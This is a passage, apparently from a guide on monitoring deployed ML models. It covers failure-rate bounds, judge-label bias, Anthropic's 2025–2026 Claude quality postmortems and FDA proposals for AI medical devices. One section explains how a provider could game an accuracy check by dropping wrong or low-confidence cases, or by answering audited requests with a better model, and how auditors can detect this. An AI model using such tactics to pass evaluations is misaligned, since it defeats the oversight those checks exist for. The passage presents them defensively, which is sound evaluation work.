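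After 1,000 clean cases, the severe failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about four failures a week at 200 cases per day. To lower this bound to 1 in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 clean cases, which cost $45,000 to label at $1.50 each. If one of them turns out to be a failure, the bound rises to 4.7/n for n cases, and the owner needs about 47,000 cases in total. At 1,000 labels a month, even the first 30,000 take two and a half years, and by then the oldest may no longer represent the target distribution.

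Knowing where failures occur greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose severe failures are possible only in 5% of cases, such as questions to a medical chatbot about doses, and a simple rule identifies these cases. If a sample of 1,500 of them contains no severe failures, the severe failure rate is at most 0.2% among such cases and at most 1 in 10,000 over all traffic. This takes a twentieth of the labels that sampling from all traffic would need, but the bound fails if the rule misses some dangerous cases.

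An accuracy margin doesn't protect against rare failures, because a failure in 1 of 10,000 cases changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If even the lowest achievable bound on the failure rate is too high, the model's owner has to limit the consequences of a failure, for example by having a pharmacist confirm every dose.

### Labels that share the model's errors

All these calculations treat the labels as true, but annotators make mistakes. The effect depends on whether their mistakes resemble the model's. With 62 land-use classes, a careless annotator will rarely pick the same wrong label as the model, so careless mistakes mostly make correct predictions look like errors. This makes the model seem less accurate than it is and leads to false alarms.

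Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose that a judge, either a person or a language model that grades another model's answers, accepts a share s of the wrong answers and all the right ones. With true accuracy A, the measured accuracy is

A + s(1 − A).

If A is 56% and s is 10%, the check gives an accuracy of 60.4%. If experts measured the source accuracy at 62% without such mistakes, the drop appears to be 1.6 points instead of six. The model then passes because the apparent drop is within the five-point margin, however many labels the judge supplies.

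The owner can remove most of this error by using the same judge on the source and the target. The measured source figure would then be 65.8%, and the measured drop would be 5.4 points, close to the true six. But this works only if the judge is equally lenient on both.

That condition fails under concept shift. If malls have become warehouses that look the same from above, annotators who see only the satellite image will label them "shopping mall", just as the model does. A labelled check will then miss the change, as label-free checks do. At least some labels have to come from information that the model did not have, such as a site visit or a business register.

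Such independent labels can also be used to estimate s. Suppose that experts re-label 200 cases and find 88 wrong answers, nine of which the judge had accepted. The estimate of s is then 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5.5% to 18%. Solving the formula for A over this interval turns the reported 60.4% into an accuracy between about 52% and 58%. This range is wider than the five-point margin, so many expert labels are still needed even with a judge.

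### Samples that someone has chosen

The suitability filter relies on good faith, which someone who wants the model to pass can easily exploit. Suppose a model gets 560 of 1,000 labelled cases right, and the provider drops 60 of the cases it got wrong as "unreadable". The measured accuracy rises from 56% to 560/940, or 59.6%.

A label-free test is even easier to manipulate, because anyone with the model's scores can sort the cases by them. Suppose the average estimated probability of being right is 0.55, and the tenth of the images with the lowest estimates averages 0.15. If the provider removes that tenth, the average rises to 0.594, a gain of more than four points that requires no true labels. The significance level does not protect against this, because the test assumes the remaining images are a random sample.

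An independent auditor can make it harder to bias the labelled sample. The auditor draws the random numbers that select cases for labelling only after the provider has handed over a complete log, and counts every missing or unreadable case as an error. The auditor can also compare the average estimate in the labelled sample with that in the whole log. If 200 labelled images average 0.66 and the log averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference is more than three standard errors, and somebody has probably picked easy cases. This comparison does not detect tampering if someone has removed only confident errors. None of these steps helps if the provider edits the log or answers audited requests with a better model.

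A sample can also be unrepresentative without anyone being dishonest, for example when the tests run on a different system from the one that serves users.

### Faults that a language model's developer missed

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults in the software that runs Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The models themselves had not changed.

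From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load over its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

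The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from a change meant to improve how the system chooses the next piece of text. (Anthropic gives the date of this change as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.) Engineers removed a workaround they thought was no longer needed, which exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable continuation. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

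Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released new versions to small groups of users first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture the loss of quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The size of the routing error helps explain this. While it affected 0.8% of requests, it could lower the overall success rate by at most 0.8 points. If the normal success rate is 80%, a test at the 5% level needs more than 15,000 graded requests to detect a fall of that size four times out of five. Fewer than 50 are enough to detect a fall of 16 points, the most possible in the worst hour. But an evaluation of any size would have missed the fault if its requests did not pass through the faulty routing.

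Users noticed the problem first, but their complaints in early August were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules then slowed the engineers because they limit access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they also make engineers rely more on volunteered cases, which are not a random sample.

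Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

Seven months later, it had to explain three more faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to changes in the programming tool and related products:

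| Change | Start | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Senseless text made probable | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Best continuation sometimes excluded | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted repeatedly | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
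| Strict limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Again, neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from the length limits, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. The fault that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It occurred only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

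The reduction in reasoning was a deliberate choice, not a fault in this sense. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waiting times, and the company judged the exchange worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic now calls it the wrong tradeoff. In the suitability filter's terms, Anthropic measured the loss roughly correctly but allowed too wide a margin.

These accounts come from the company whose checks failed, and they don't include the number of bad answers or the size of the evaluations. But the dates and causes are specific enough to show that the longest delays occurred with faults that affected few requests and with a loss that the developer had accepted in advance.

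### From alarm to action

An alarm reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, so the delay in the formula at the start includes the time they take to act. If the satellite model's owner needs two weeks to agree on a response, the model makes another 140 errors above tolerance.

**Rollback**, or returning to an earlier version, is quick and suits faults that the owner has introduced. It also takes little effort, so the owner can use it on weak evidence. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway. The first rollback may be incomplete, so an owner should check again afterwards. Anthropic had reversed the change for one model on 4 September, but its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records only on 12 September that another model, Opus 3, was affected too. If the world has changed instead of the software, an earlier version is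 likely to be just as outdated.

Human review can keep a weakened model in use. Suppose the satellite model gets 52% of 200 daily images right, and people check the 60 images with the lowest confidence estimates, of which the model gets 30% right. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they correct 42 of the 96 daily errors and raise the final map's accuracy to 73%. The other 54 errors remain because they are in images with higher confidence estimates, which nobody checks.

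Suspending the model helps only if its replacement is more accurate. In an earlier example, the replacement was an older map that is right for 50% of sites. At 52% accuracy, the model is outside its margin but still better than the map, so suspending it would slightly reduce accuracy. At the 48.6% measured on the images from 2017, suspension would help.

None of these measures corrects errors the model has already made. After the 37 days in the first example, the map contains about 740 more wrong labels than it would have without the fall in accuracy, half of them within the tolerance. The owner has to find and correct these separately, which requires a log of the model's answers.

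It is best to decide how to respond to each result before the checks begin, because a result can otherwise lose its meaning. A user who carries on after an INCONCLUSIVE result from the suitability filter is in practice presuming that the model is fit, whatever the test was designed to do.

### What a medical regulator asks for

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observes that many of these devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asks manufacturers, hospitals and others how they monitor devices in use, how they combine expert review with automated checks, what triggers a closer examination, and how they define and respond to a loss of performance. The FDA proposes no threshold or sample size in the request,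 and states that the request is not guidance.

In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA goes a little further, writing that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a device's performance once it is on the market, so that they can identify and respond to changes.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the proposals. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving a device in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could consist of repeated benchmark tests, clinician reviews of a sample of outputs, and tracking for signs of decline. The discussion paper also ranks devices by how independently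 they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

The safety of such an exchange depends on how fast and sensitive the monitoring is. If clinicians review 300 outputs a month and find no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous outputs could still be 1%. Repeated benchmark tests can miss a fault for the reasons seen with Claude.

Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, doubts that the FDA will make the exchange, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. She also points out that current quality rules require new tests when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative model may drift without a design change. The monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

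Many manufacturers will build on another company's language model. Under the proposals, that company could submit a file about its model to the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The sponsor also depends on the other company's servers, so routing errors like Anthropic's could lower the quality of a medical device even when its own software has not changed.

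FDA is accepting comments on the discussion paper until 19 October 2026. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it stresses that the paper does not set out the agency's expectations for manufacturers. Firmer rules may follow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months include finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.
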